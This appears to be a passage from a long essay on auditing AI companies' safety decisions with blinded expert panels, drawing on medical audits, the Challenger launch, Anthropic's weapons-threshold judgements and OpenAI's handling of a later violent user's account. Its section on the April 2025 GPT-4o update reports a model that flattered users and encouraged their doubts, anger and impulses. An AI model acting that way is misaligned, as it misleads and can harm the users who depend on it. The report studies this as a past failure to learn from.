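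The written summaries are a separate weakness. The first author wrote all of them after reviewing the records as one of the two open examiners, so she knew which babies had died. She removed the explicit information about the newborns, but she still had to choose what to include and how much space to give it. A writer who knows the outcome may spend three sentences on a slow response to the heart rate if the baby died, and half a sentence if the baby lived. The blinded pair would then have picked up her view of the case without learning the outcome. The copies of the original traces offered some protection, because the blinded examiners could check that part of the evidence directly. An AI company would repeat this mistake if it asked the manager of an incident response to summarise the file for a blinded panel.

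An older Danish audit of breech births from 1982 to 1992 offers a rough comparison. Its title describes it as blinded, and it was led by one of the Norwegian study's blinded examiners. Bjellmo and colleagues report that it found suboptimal care in 42% of 12 births that ended in death and in 30% of 23 births in which the baby survived. The gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 30 in Norway. Bjellmo and colleagues attribute the lower rate among Norwegian survivors to general improvements in care since the Danish births. That may be correct, but the Norwegian study's open examiners might also have been readier to call care good when they knew the baby had survived. The numbers are too small, and the two studies too different, to tell which explanation is right.

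The Norwegian team could have avoided the problem with little extra work by publishing the answers the blinded pair gave before the meeting. The joint discussion would still have been useful for working out what had gone wrong in each birth. According to the article, anonymised data are available on request, subject to ethical and data-protection approval, so if the original questionnaires survive, someone may still be able to find out what the two blinded examiners thought.

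## Choosing the decisions and the question put to reviewers

An auditor first has to choose which decisions to review. The selection should include successes as well as failures, which are the obvious candidates because somebody has already complained about them. As the New Zealand births showed, findings about failures mean little without successes to compare them with.

### Failures, complete sets and samples

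Suppose a company made 60 safety decisions in two years, and serious harm followed six of them. An auditor reviews the six and finds that in four, staff had relied on a test with weak elicitation. If staff had also relied on equally weak tests in 36 of the 54 decisions that turned out well, the share is two-thirds in both groups, and the weak tests don't help explain the failures. Relying on such tests may still be bad practice, but the six failures are not evidence that it is.

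Suppose instead that staff had relied on weak tests in only nine of the 54 successes. Four of the 13 decisions based on a weak test would then have gone wrong (31%), compared with two of the other 47 (4%). The auditor who read only the six failures would have written the same report in both situations.

Reviewing all 60 decisions would include every failure and prevent the company from choosing which decisions to submit, but having a panel read 60 files is costly. A random sample costs less and still gives a fair estimate of how often experts disagree with the company, but it can easily miss the failures. Ten decisions drawn at random from these 60 would include one failure on average, with about a one-in-three chance of including none.

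The auditor could also keep all six failures and add two successes for comparison with each, making 18 files. For that amount of reading, the auditor would probably learn the most from this design about how failures differ from successes. But failures would make up a third of the files instead of a tenth, so the raw percentages would be misleading. Nine of the 54 successes relied on weak tests, so 12 successes drawn at random would include about two of those. The auditor would see weak tests in four failures and two successes, and might conclude that two-thirds of decisions based on weak tests go wrong.

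To correct this, the auditor gives each comparison case a weight of 54 ÷ 12 = 4.5. The two weak tests then count as nine, which gives the correct failure rate of 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. This correction requires the company to disclose how many decisions it made in total, and it assumes that the comparison cases were drawn at random. If the auditor picks them because they resemble the failures, they no longer represent all 54 successes, and the auditor has to calculate the weights separately for each group of similar decisions.

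The best design depends on how often a company makes that type of decision. A company with hundreds of millions of users decides about suspicious accounts all the time, so an auditor can take every known failure, matched comparison cases and a separate random sample. Releases and threshold judgements are rare enough that the auditor should usually take all of them.

### Matching when there are few decisions

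A good comparison case is one the decision-makers would have considered similar at the time. It should involve the same type of decision and danger, at around the same date, with similar amounts of evidence and apparent risk. The auditor should judge similarity from documents that predate the cut-off, preferably without knowing which case went badly.

The auditor should not match cases on the factor under study. Suppose the audit is meant to find out whether trouble is more likely when leaders overrule their staff. If the auditor accepts only comparison cases in which leaders also overruled their staff, the two groups won't differ in that respect and the audit can't answer the question.

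The decisions that "turned out well" in the comparison group are those with no known harm, and a few of them may be undiscovered failures. For example, a company that bans a user and hears nothing more may not know what the user did next.

An auditor can quickly run out of cases, as Anthropic's judgements about biological and chemical weapons show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic judged at least five models against CB-2 and decided each time that the model fell short.

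Anthropic was surer of some decisions than others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic then placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating on 1 September, with "some uncertainty", and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

An auditor could put all five to a panel, but they would not be independent tests of Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supports its conclusion partly by noting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. An auditor who can submit only one of the two should choose Mythos 5.1, because the Opus 5.5 judgement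 partly depends on it.

A set in which the company always gave the same answer has another weakness. Reviewers who agree with "not crossed" five times may be reading carefully, or they may be people who would never say "crossed". The auditor needs some files for which "crossed" is a plausible answer, and there are several places to look:

- Earlier judgements about a lower threshold, such as CB-1, which Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached.
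- Judgements by other companies. Reviewers would have to apply each company's own definition, though, since OpenAI's "Critical" level is about enabling an expert and CB-2 is about replacing one.
- Altered files, in which the auditor takes a real file and raises the test results, much as Caplan and colleagues changed the injury in real anaesthesia cases.

Altered files can show whether reviewers respond to stronger evidence but not how often the company errs, so the auditor has to leave them out of the error count.

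Going further back would supply more real cases, but the rules may have changed since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the new wording is narrower because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. A model could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one, so the auditor has to record which wording applied to each judgement.

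### Hiding the outcome and hiding the decision

The medical experiments hid what happened to the patient, but a reviewer can also be influenced by knowing what the original decision-maker chose. A reviewer who knows that a company's own specialists decided a model was safe may defer to them or, out of distrust for the company, look for reasons to disagree. Both effects are possible even if nothing has happened since the decision.

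For many releases, the auditor can hide both the decision and its outcome from reviewers. They could receive the evidence on the GPT-4o update, for instance, without learning that OpenAI released it and then withdrew it. The auditor can often do the same for decisions about incidents, although the outcome tends to become known only when the company did too little. If a company reports a user to the police and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the report prevented one.

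Threshold judgements often have no visible outcome, so the auditor has little to hide from reviewers except the company's own verdict. If a company wrongly decides that a model can't replace a weapons expert, the mistake is discovered only if someone exploits it and investigators trace the help back to the model. A company that decides the model can replace one adds safeguards, which may prevent the harm that would have shown the decision was right.

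Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 is a good candidate for re-adjudication. Anthropic published it in the system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. The company announced the model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and is open to all users. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings of one exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and they are mixed.

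Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as overestimating how novel a small change to existing work was. Teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic thought might be caused by the software around the model rather than its abilities.

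One expert might see a capable assistant that lacks a specialist's judgement, while another might focus on how it nearly doubled its value in two months and would have scored higher with better software. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the threshold. Outside reviewers of the previous model also agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Their agreement is some evidence, since both were willing to criticise the company, and Mowshowitz rejects its verdict on research automation in the same post. But they all knew Anthropic's answer beforehand. A panel that received the test results without the verdict would show how many experts reach the same conclusion independently.

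Another way to get an unaided answer is to collect it before the company announces its own. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. No later event could have influenced that view. However, Anthropic supplied some of the information and could review and edit METR's text before METR approved it. If outside testers deposited their first draft with a third party before the company saw it, an auditor could later use the draft as an independent judgement without blinding anyone.

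### What to ask, and in what order

The simplest question is "What would you have decided?" The answers show how many experts would have made each choice. The auditor should list the options that were actually available, including a delay to gather more evidence. For a threshold judgement, reviewers also need to be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive, because "not crossed" can mean either that the tests showed the ability was absent or only that they failed to show it was present.

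Asking reviewers whether a decision was reasonable sets a lower bar than asking whether they would have made it themselves. Suppose 12 experts read the file on an incident that a company did not report to the police. Eight would have called the police, but nine think it was reasonable not to. The company's critics can accurately report that two-thirds of the experts would have acted differently, and the company can accurately reply that three-quarters found its decision defensible. The company's figure is more relevant to whether anyone deserves blame, while the critics' figure is more relevant to whether the company should act differently next time.

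The usual wording, "Was the company's decision reasonable?", reveals what the company decided. The auditor can avoid this by asking reviewers to mark every option a competent decision-maker could reasonably have chosen, and then checking whether the company's choice is among them.

A question about the likelihood of harm needs a defined event, a period and a condition. For a suspicious account, the auditor might ask, "How likely is this user to seriously injure someone within a year if nobody tells the police?" The auditor should then ask how likely it is if somebody does. Suppose the answers are 2% and 1%. On average, reporting 100 such accounts would prevent one attack and send the police to 98 people who would not have attacked anyone. Two reviewers can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to report, because they weigh safety and privacy differently. Without the numbers,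 the auditor could not tell whether the reviewers disagreed about that or about the facts.

For threshold judgements, it is more useful to ask reviewers for a criterion than for a probability. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. Before showing reviewers the results, an auditor can give them a description of the tests and ask them to write down which results would count as crossing it. A reviewer who writes "at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility" has set a standard that the recorded score of 3 fails to meet. If most reviewers can't name any result that would settle the question, the tests may have influenced the verdict less than the company thinks.

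Asking reviewers "What else would you have asked for?" distinguishes poor judgement from thin evidence. The review of Mythos 5.1 shows what the answers might look like. The reviewers accepted Anthropic's verdict, which is all a yes-or-no question would have recorded, but objected that it depended heavily on a small number of human experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, they estimated that the human participants had been given two to ten times the model's resources, and they wanted to see how the model's score changed with more computing power. They also wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data.

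The auditor then has to find out which of the requested items the company could have obtained at the time. Failing to run a two-day test reflects worse on a company than failing to run one that didn't exist yet.

The order of the questions matters because each answer can influence the next. A reviewer who has just voted to release a model may give a low estimate of the risk in order to seem consistent, so it is probably better to ask for the estimate first. The request for missing evidence should come after the decision, since a reviewer who has just listed six gaps in a file is likely to feel less willing to act on it. A workable sequence is:

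1. Show the rule and a description of the evidence, and ask which findings would be decisive.
2. Show the full file and ask for the probability of harm.
3. Ask for the reviewer's own decision.
4. Ask which other options would have been reasonable.
5. Ask what further evidence the reviewer would have wanted.
6. Lock the answers, and only then reveal what the company decided.

Anything a reviewer adds after the last step can be useful for learning lessons, but the auditor should record it separately. Putting a number on the risk before deciding may make reviewers more calculating than the people who made the original decision. An auditor with enough reviewers could check for this by asking half of them for the decision first and comparing the two groups' answers.

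### The standard in force then, and today's

Reviewers also need to know which rule to apply. An auditor judging how a company behaved should give them the rule in force when the decision was made, or the current rule if the aim is to learn what the company would do now. If the current rule leads to a different answer, the company may have improved its rule, but that doesn't show that anyone misapplied the old one.

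OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account shows how easily the two become confused. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI dated 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

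The company has described the threshold it applied in two ways. Soon after the attack, according to The Standard, it said the account had not shown a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan for next year would be enough for a report to the police under the first wording but not under the second. An auditor would therefore need the text that staff were using in June 2025, rather than either later description.

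The Standard, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that about a dozen employees debated what to do at the time, and that some saw signs of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the province of British Columbia. The suit makes the stronger claim, untested in court, that the review team as a whole recommended a report and that management refused.

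The debate is valuable evidence because no participant could have known about the attack. If the employees wrote down their views individually, those notes are the closest thing to a blinded panel this decision will ever have, although the participants worked for the company and could influence one another.

O'Leary's letter also says that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. She explains this by changes the company had made several months earlier, rather than by hindsight. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to see a potential risk of imminent violence. Specialists also now help assess difficult cases.

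But everyone who considered the account in February 2026 knew what its owner had done. The looser criteria leave more to judgement, and the Norwegian birth audit suggests that knowing the outcome may most influence questions that depend on judgement. O'Leary attributes the changed answer to "continued learnings", which could include the attack itself. Between the first answer and the second, the criteria were loosened and the attack became known, so nobody can tell from her statement how much each change contributed.

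An auditor could separate them with four groups of reviewers. All would get the same file, ending just before the decision of June 2025. The auditor would randomly assign each reviewer to the old or the new criteria, and to be told about the attack or not. Drawing all four groups from the same pool of experts keeps the company's new specialists from becoming a third difference. The percentages here are invented:

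| Share who would refer the account | Not told of the attack | Told of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria of June 2025 | 30% | 55% |
| Criteria of February 2026 | 60% | 80% |

OpenAI's statement amounts to comparing the top left cell with the bottom right, a difference of 50 percentage points. Among reviewers who don't know about the attack, the new criteria raise referrals by 30 points, and telling reviewers about it adds another 20. In the other order, knowing about the attack adds 25 points under the old criteria, and the new criteria add another 25. The two breakdowns differ because knowing about the attack raises referrals slightly less under the new criteria (20 points) than under the old (25), so an auditor should publish all four cells.

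Each cell is relevant to a different dispute. Only the top left helps show whether OpenAI's leaders applied their own rule sensibly. If 80% of the reviewers in that cell chose to refer the account, the employees who reportedly urged a report would have been right even under the old criteria. The bottom left tests O'Leary's claim. If 90% of reviewers there chose to refer the account, that would mean the new criteria lead to a referral even without hindsight. If only 35% did, compared with 80% in the bottom right, that would suggest the company was mostly reacting to the attack.

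However, the auditor cannot tell from one account whether the new criteria are better, because they might lead to a referral here and also in hundreds of harmless cases. The auditor should therefore add other accounts that staff reviewed for violent content at around the same time, including some that OpenAI referred. Many people would accept the new criteria if they raised referrals of accounts with no known attack from 5% to 10%, but might not if the figure rose to 50%. OpenAI has defended its narrow policy by saying that broader alerts could cause unintended harm, and the auditor can only learn how large that harm would be from comparison cases.

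### The dispute over the records

An audit like this needs the conversations that staff read in June 2025, which OpenAI has resisted releasing. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, by early September 2026. Altman had apologised to Tumbler Ridge in the spring for not alerting the police. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the newest lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation.

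Later that month, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and a court there could more easily compel evidence (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. Its attorney general said that the decision not to report was made in the United States and that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records.

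OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation. In October, the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the California court ruled that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to keep the chat logs sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on stored communications. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that the press had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the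 logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for keeping those passages sealed.

The released logs will not serve as a decision file as they stand. The attacker opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the attack, so an auditor would have to remove anything written there. The withheld passages may be among those that most alarmed the staff, and reviewers would need to read them under confidentiality. OpenAI would also have to supply its June 2025 criteria, the employees' notes and the comparison accounts, which the logs won't contain. If the lawsuits reach trial, jurors may see more of this material, but they will judge the decision knowing that eight people died.

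## Assembling the file of what was known

Companies rarely keep a decision file ready for an auditor. Somebody has to build one afterwards from test logs, emails and half-finished memos, and that person usually knows how the decision turned out. Much of the work is keeping that knowledge from influencing what they include.

### From the cut-off to a frozen file

A workable procedure has six steps:

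1. Fix the cut-off. The auditor picks the last moment at which the decision-makers could still have chosen differently, and writes it down before looking for documents.
2. Collect dated records, such as test logs, messages, meeting notes and drafts. Interviews given after the event stay out.
3. Undo later edits. People go on changing shared documents after a decision, so the auditor uses the version history to restore each one to its state at the cut-off.
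4. List what is missing, and why.
5. Have a second person check the selection. Someone who does not know the outcome reads a random sample of the records the compiler left out and says which of them belong in the file.
6. Freeze the file. The auditor computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposits it with a third party. Corrections go into a dated addendum.

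In the fourth step, the reason for a gap matters as much as the gap. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026), a paper on safety testing in drug discovery, separates results that were never produced from results that exist but that reviewers can't get. A company's failure to run a test may count against its decision, but if it ran the test and won't hand over the result, as in the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs, the gap limits the audit and shows nothing about the quality of the original judgement.

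### Challenger and the missing flights

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger shows how far these choices can change a verdict. NASA launched it in freezing weather on 28 January 1986. Hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers conferred for about half an hour and withdrew the advice.

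The file's cut-off date could by itself decide how reviewers judge this case. When the launch managers met on 25 January, they expected temperatures in the mid-sixties. By the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast was for about 11 hours in the low twenties. A file that ended with the earlier meeting would contain no forecast of cold weather, so reviewers would have no reason to object to the launch because of the cold.

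The choice of flights matters just as much. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that on the last evening the managers had compared only the flights on which the O-rings had suffered heat damage. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission then added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
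|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its dividing line after seeing the results. Damage also did not mean failure, since all 24 flights survived launch. But the table makes it very hard to argue that temperature was irrelevant, and the managers had been arguing about whether it mattered.

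If one compiler includes only the charts Thiokol showed that evening and another adds the 17 undamaged flights, their reviewers will probably reach different verdicts, even though neither compiler has invented anything.

### Carter Racing

Including the undamaged flights may still not be enough. In 1988, Brittain and Sitkin turned the launch decision into a teaching case called Carter Racing, in which the shuttle becomes a racing car and the O-ring damage becomes engine failure. Teachers often describe how their classes vote, but *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) gives published results for a modified version.

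Graduate business students in Paris read the case, and the analysis covered the 290 who were certain they didn't know it. Each student had to choose between racing, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which was sure to cost money. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed. A second, on a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Anyone who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature.

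Of the 108 students who had received no special training, 72% chose to race. The other 182 had already played a video game that teaches players to resist confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Of these, 59% chose to race. Each student's group depended on when they happened to book their training, so this was not a randomised trial, but the difference held up when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had trained within a day or so of the case.

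Most students in both groups therefore made the same choice as NASA, with the missing data in front of them. The study doesn't show how much the second graph helped, because every student had it. Experienced engineers might do better than business students, and the story and prize money in the case both encourage racing. Still, an auditor can't assume that reviewers will notice a fact just because it is in the file.

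Merging the two graphs into one would give reviewers an analysis that the decision-makers lacked, if nobody had the merged graph at the time. It is better to keep the remaining records in reserve and release them on request. If a reviewer asks about the flights with no damage, the auditor provides the data and records the request and any change in the reviewer's answer. The reviewers then do some of the selecting, and the auditor learns how many of them thought to ask. This takes more time, and the reviewers end up having read different things, so the auditor should collect a first verdict from everyone before releasing anything.

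### What they had read, what the organisation held, what it could have found

"What was known" covers several bodies of evidence. Some people in the two organisations knew about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice and its engineers' continuing opposition, but the commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not.

| Layer | Contents for the top launch officials |
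|---|---|
| What they had read or heard | Readiness certificates that did not mention the O-rings; the forecast; concerns about the effects of cold on the launch pad |
| What NASA or Thiokol held | A formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage, waived six times in a row; NASA engineers' memos from 1978 and 1979 objecting to the joint; Thiokol's advice not to launch below 53°F |
| What they could have found out in time | Possibly, a comparison of all earlier flights by temperature |

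The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Its members knew the shuttle had been lost when they wrote this, but a blinded panel could test their claim. Reviewers would decide whether to launch after reading the top layer alone, then decide again after reading the second layer. If nine out of ten would launch after reading the top layer but only two out of ten after reading both, that would support the commission, and the main failure would be that warnings did not reach the people in charge. If seven out of ten would still launch after reading everything, better communication would probably not have saved the crew.

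What belongs in each layer also depends on whose decision is under review. The four Thiokol managers who withdrew the advice had just listened to their engineers argue against the launch, so for them most of the second layer belongs in the first. An auditor who wants to judge both groups needs a separate file for each.

The auditor should rely on records from the time wherever possible to work out who had read what. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, testified that "everyone" had known about the O-ring concern and that the readiness records would show it. The commission searched several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's last flight and found no mention of the concern. Of two other NASA managers who were on the same telephone call the afternoon before the launch, one remembered Thiokol recommending a delay and the other remembered only that Thiokol had raised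 questions.

Records from the time can also be wrong. NASA's problem-tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed on 23 January 1986, although nobody had solved it. Mulloy testified that staff had entered the closure by mistake while a request from Thiokol was still under review. A compiler should leave such an entry uncorrected, because a corrected file would give reviewers better information than people had then. The entry's date also helps in checking later explanations. Mulloy and a colleague blamed the closure for the silence at the readiness review, but NASA held that review on 15 January, eight days before the final entry, so that entry can't explain the silence. An earlier entry, from December, might explain it, although it recorded only that the contractor had asked for closure.

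The third layer is the hardest to define, as the undamaged flights show. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that a single graph of damage against temperature for all flights would have stopped the launch, and he blamed the engineers for not drawing it. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures but did not have them. They also pointed out that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ widely. At the January 1985 launch, the air was 64°F, but the O-rings had warmed to only an estimated 53°F after an exceptionally cold spell.

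Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so an auditor would want to see the requests for data. If those requests exist, Tufte's graph does not belong in a file meant to judge what the engineers presented that night, when they had a few hours to make their case. It might belong in a file meant to judge NASA and Thiokol, because Boisjoly had suspected the cold since the January 1985 flight and they had had a year to compile a list of temperatures. The auditor should therefore write down who could have obtained each item, what reason they had to look, and how long it would have taken before adding it to this layer.

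### How a compiler slants a file without a false word

A compiler can slant a file by leaving out records or, more subtly, by summarising them, even with every fact in place. For example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that before the launch "some expert testers had indicated that the model behavior 'felt' slightly off". Two days later, the AI researcher Lambert retold this in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) as "OpenAI's vibe testers sensed something was wrong".

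Lambert's sentence leaves out "some" and "slightly", so a reviewer who read only that sentence would think the warning was stronger than the testers may have made it. He was not being unfair to the company, which he defends elsewhere in his essay. OpenAI also makes the testers' remarks sound stronger a few paragraphs later in its own account, where it describes them as hints of something important.

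A compiler could write either of these summaries from OpenAI's account:

- The new version did well on the company's tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some testers had reservations about its tone.
- Experienced testers felt that the model's behaviour was off. The company had no launch test for excessive agreement with users, and relied on signs that users approved.

Both summaries are accurate, but the compiler chose what to put first, how much detail to give each item and which facts to put side by side. Someone who knows about the flattery will find the second summary more informative and may not notice that it also hints at the answer. The open examiner who wrote the Norwegian birth summaries faced the same difficulty.

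One of the three main remedies is for an auditor to give reviewers the raw records without a summary. The testers' own notes show how strongly they felt. But a release may generate thousands of pages, and somebody still has to decide which to hand over.

A blind compiler, who summarises the records without knowing the outcome, has no reason to favour the page that later proved important. Somebody else must first remove everything dated after the cut-off, ideally by a mechanical rule. For a famous incident, it may be impossible to find a compiler who knows the field but hasn't heard the story. A records specialist from another industry might be able to compile the file instead, but could leave out a technical detail whose importance only an insider would recognise.

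Competing summaries can be written by people who know how the decision turned out. One person writes the best case for releasing the model and another writes the best case against, from the same records and at the same length. Each writer can point out what the other has played down. But equal length suggests equal evidence. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them apparently good, against the unease of a few testers. Two 500-word summaries would make that evidence look evenly balanced.

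For most audits, a blind compiler's summary is probably best, with the raw records attached for the items likely to decide the matter. Competing summaries are a fallback for cases so well known that no blind compiler is available. The auditor should then also give reviewers a complete index of the records, so they can see how much evidence there was on each side.

### A sample file for the GPT-4o update

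OpenAI's account of the update is unusually detailed, but it can't serve as the file because the company published it on 2 May 2025, after concluding that the release was "the wrong call". It works better as a list of what to request.

OpenAI refers to the "April 25th" update, but it began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. A compiler who took the cut-off from the name would include a day of users' reactions in the file. The cut-off for the release decision should fall before the first user received the update, preferably when OpenAI's staff approved it.

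| Evidence | What OpenAI reported afterwards | What the file needs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (fixed sets of questions, run before release) | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour | Every score, alongside the scores of the version then in use |
| A/B tests (a small share of users try the new version) | Those users seemed to like it | The results as staff saw them, with the number of users and the measures used |
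| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off; some were more concerned about tone and style | Every tester's notes, including those of testers who had no complaint |
| Changes in training | Better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, with a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The list of changes, without the later explanation of how they combined |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the launch process | A list of all the behaviours OpenAI wanted, showing which had a launch test |
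| Launch rules | Blocking safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users | The written criteria in force in April 2025 |

The missing sycophancy test needs the most care. OpenAI had no such test before the launch, but its launch process must have lacked tests for many other things too, and if the file mentions only this gap, reviewers will know where the trouble was. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the compiler can go through the whole document and mark which behaviours had a launch test. Reviewers then have a fair chance of either noticing the gap or missing it.

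The same evidence falls into layers. The people who approved the launch had the test results and knew about the testers' reservations, since OpenAI describes weighing one against the other. Staff elsewhere in the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. A test for sycophancy may belong in the third layer. Lambert notes that researchers had been publishing on the problem well before 2025, so OpenAI would not have had to start from nothing. The company's engineers would need to estimate how long a usable test would have taken to build.

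OpenAI's next decision, how to respond after the rollout, should have its own file. The company watched usage and feedback for two days after the rollout. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If the file included only what was known by Sunday evening, reviewers could choose between waiting, changing the instructions and withdrawing the update. A separate group would have to judge the release itself, because the users' complaints in this file would reveal how it turned out.

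### Did testers also worry about the updates that went well?

The verdict on the release depends mostly on how much weight the testers' unease deserved. OpenAI wrote that it should have paid closer attention to it, but did not report whether testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions too. Lambert thinks models often feel odd during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. If he is right, testers may have expressed similar doubts many times before with no bad result.

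The earlier GPT-4o updates could help answer this. OpenAI counted five major updates since May 2024 that focused on personality and helpfulness, though its wording leaves unclear whether that includes the April 2025 update. The auditor should get the testers' notes on all of them, remove the dates and version names, and ask people who don't know which update is which to rate how worried the testers sound in each set.

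Suppose there were five earlier updates and the testers sounded equally worried before three of them. Stopping whenever testers felt uneasy would then have blocked three acceptable updates as well as the bad one, and OpenAI's choice to trust its measurements looks more defensible. If the testers had never sounded worried before, their unease in April was a much better warning.

Even with no false alarms in five updates, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, using the usual 95% upper confidence limit (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With only four earlier updates, that limit rises to 53%. The auditor could add updates to other models, although different testers may have worked on them.

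The outcomes of the earlier updates are also uncertain. OpenAI did not withdraw them, but its staff were already discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o. Some earlier versions may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault, and the testers may have been right about those too.

### What a model report can supply

An auditor outside the company may have to start from the company's published documents, which for a major release usually include a system card, or model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for what such reports should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

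A company's report on a test should give an example question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to bring out the model's full ability, the scores with their uncertainty, and a comparison with human performance. Someone compiling a decision file could copy much of this straight into it. The model version is especially useful because companies sometimes test an earlier version than the one they release.

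The last group of criteria comes closer to the decision itself. The report should state:

- what the company concluded about the model's abilities and risk, and which evidence led it there
- what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether the company had committed to this in advance
- how the model's performance might improve in the near future
- how long staff had to consider the results before deployment
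- any notable disagreements about what the results meant

An auditor would otherwise have trouble recovering some of this information. A company that recorded in advance which score would cross a threshold has answered Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2. What staff could have found out also depends on how much time they had. If they had two days, they could not have run a week-long follow-up experiment unless they could have postponed the release.

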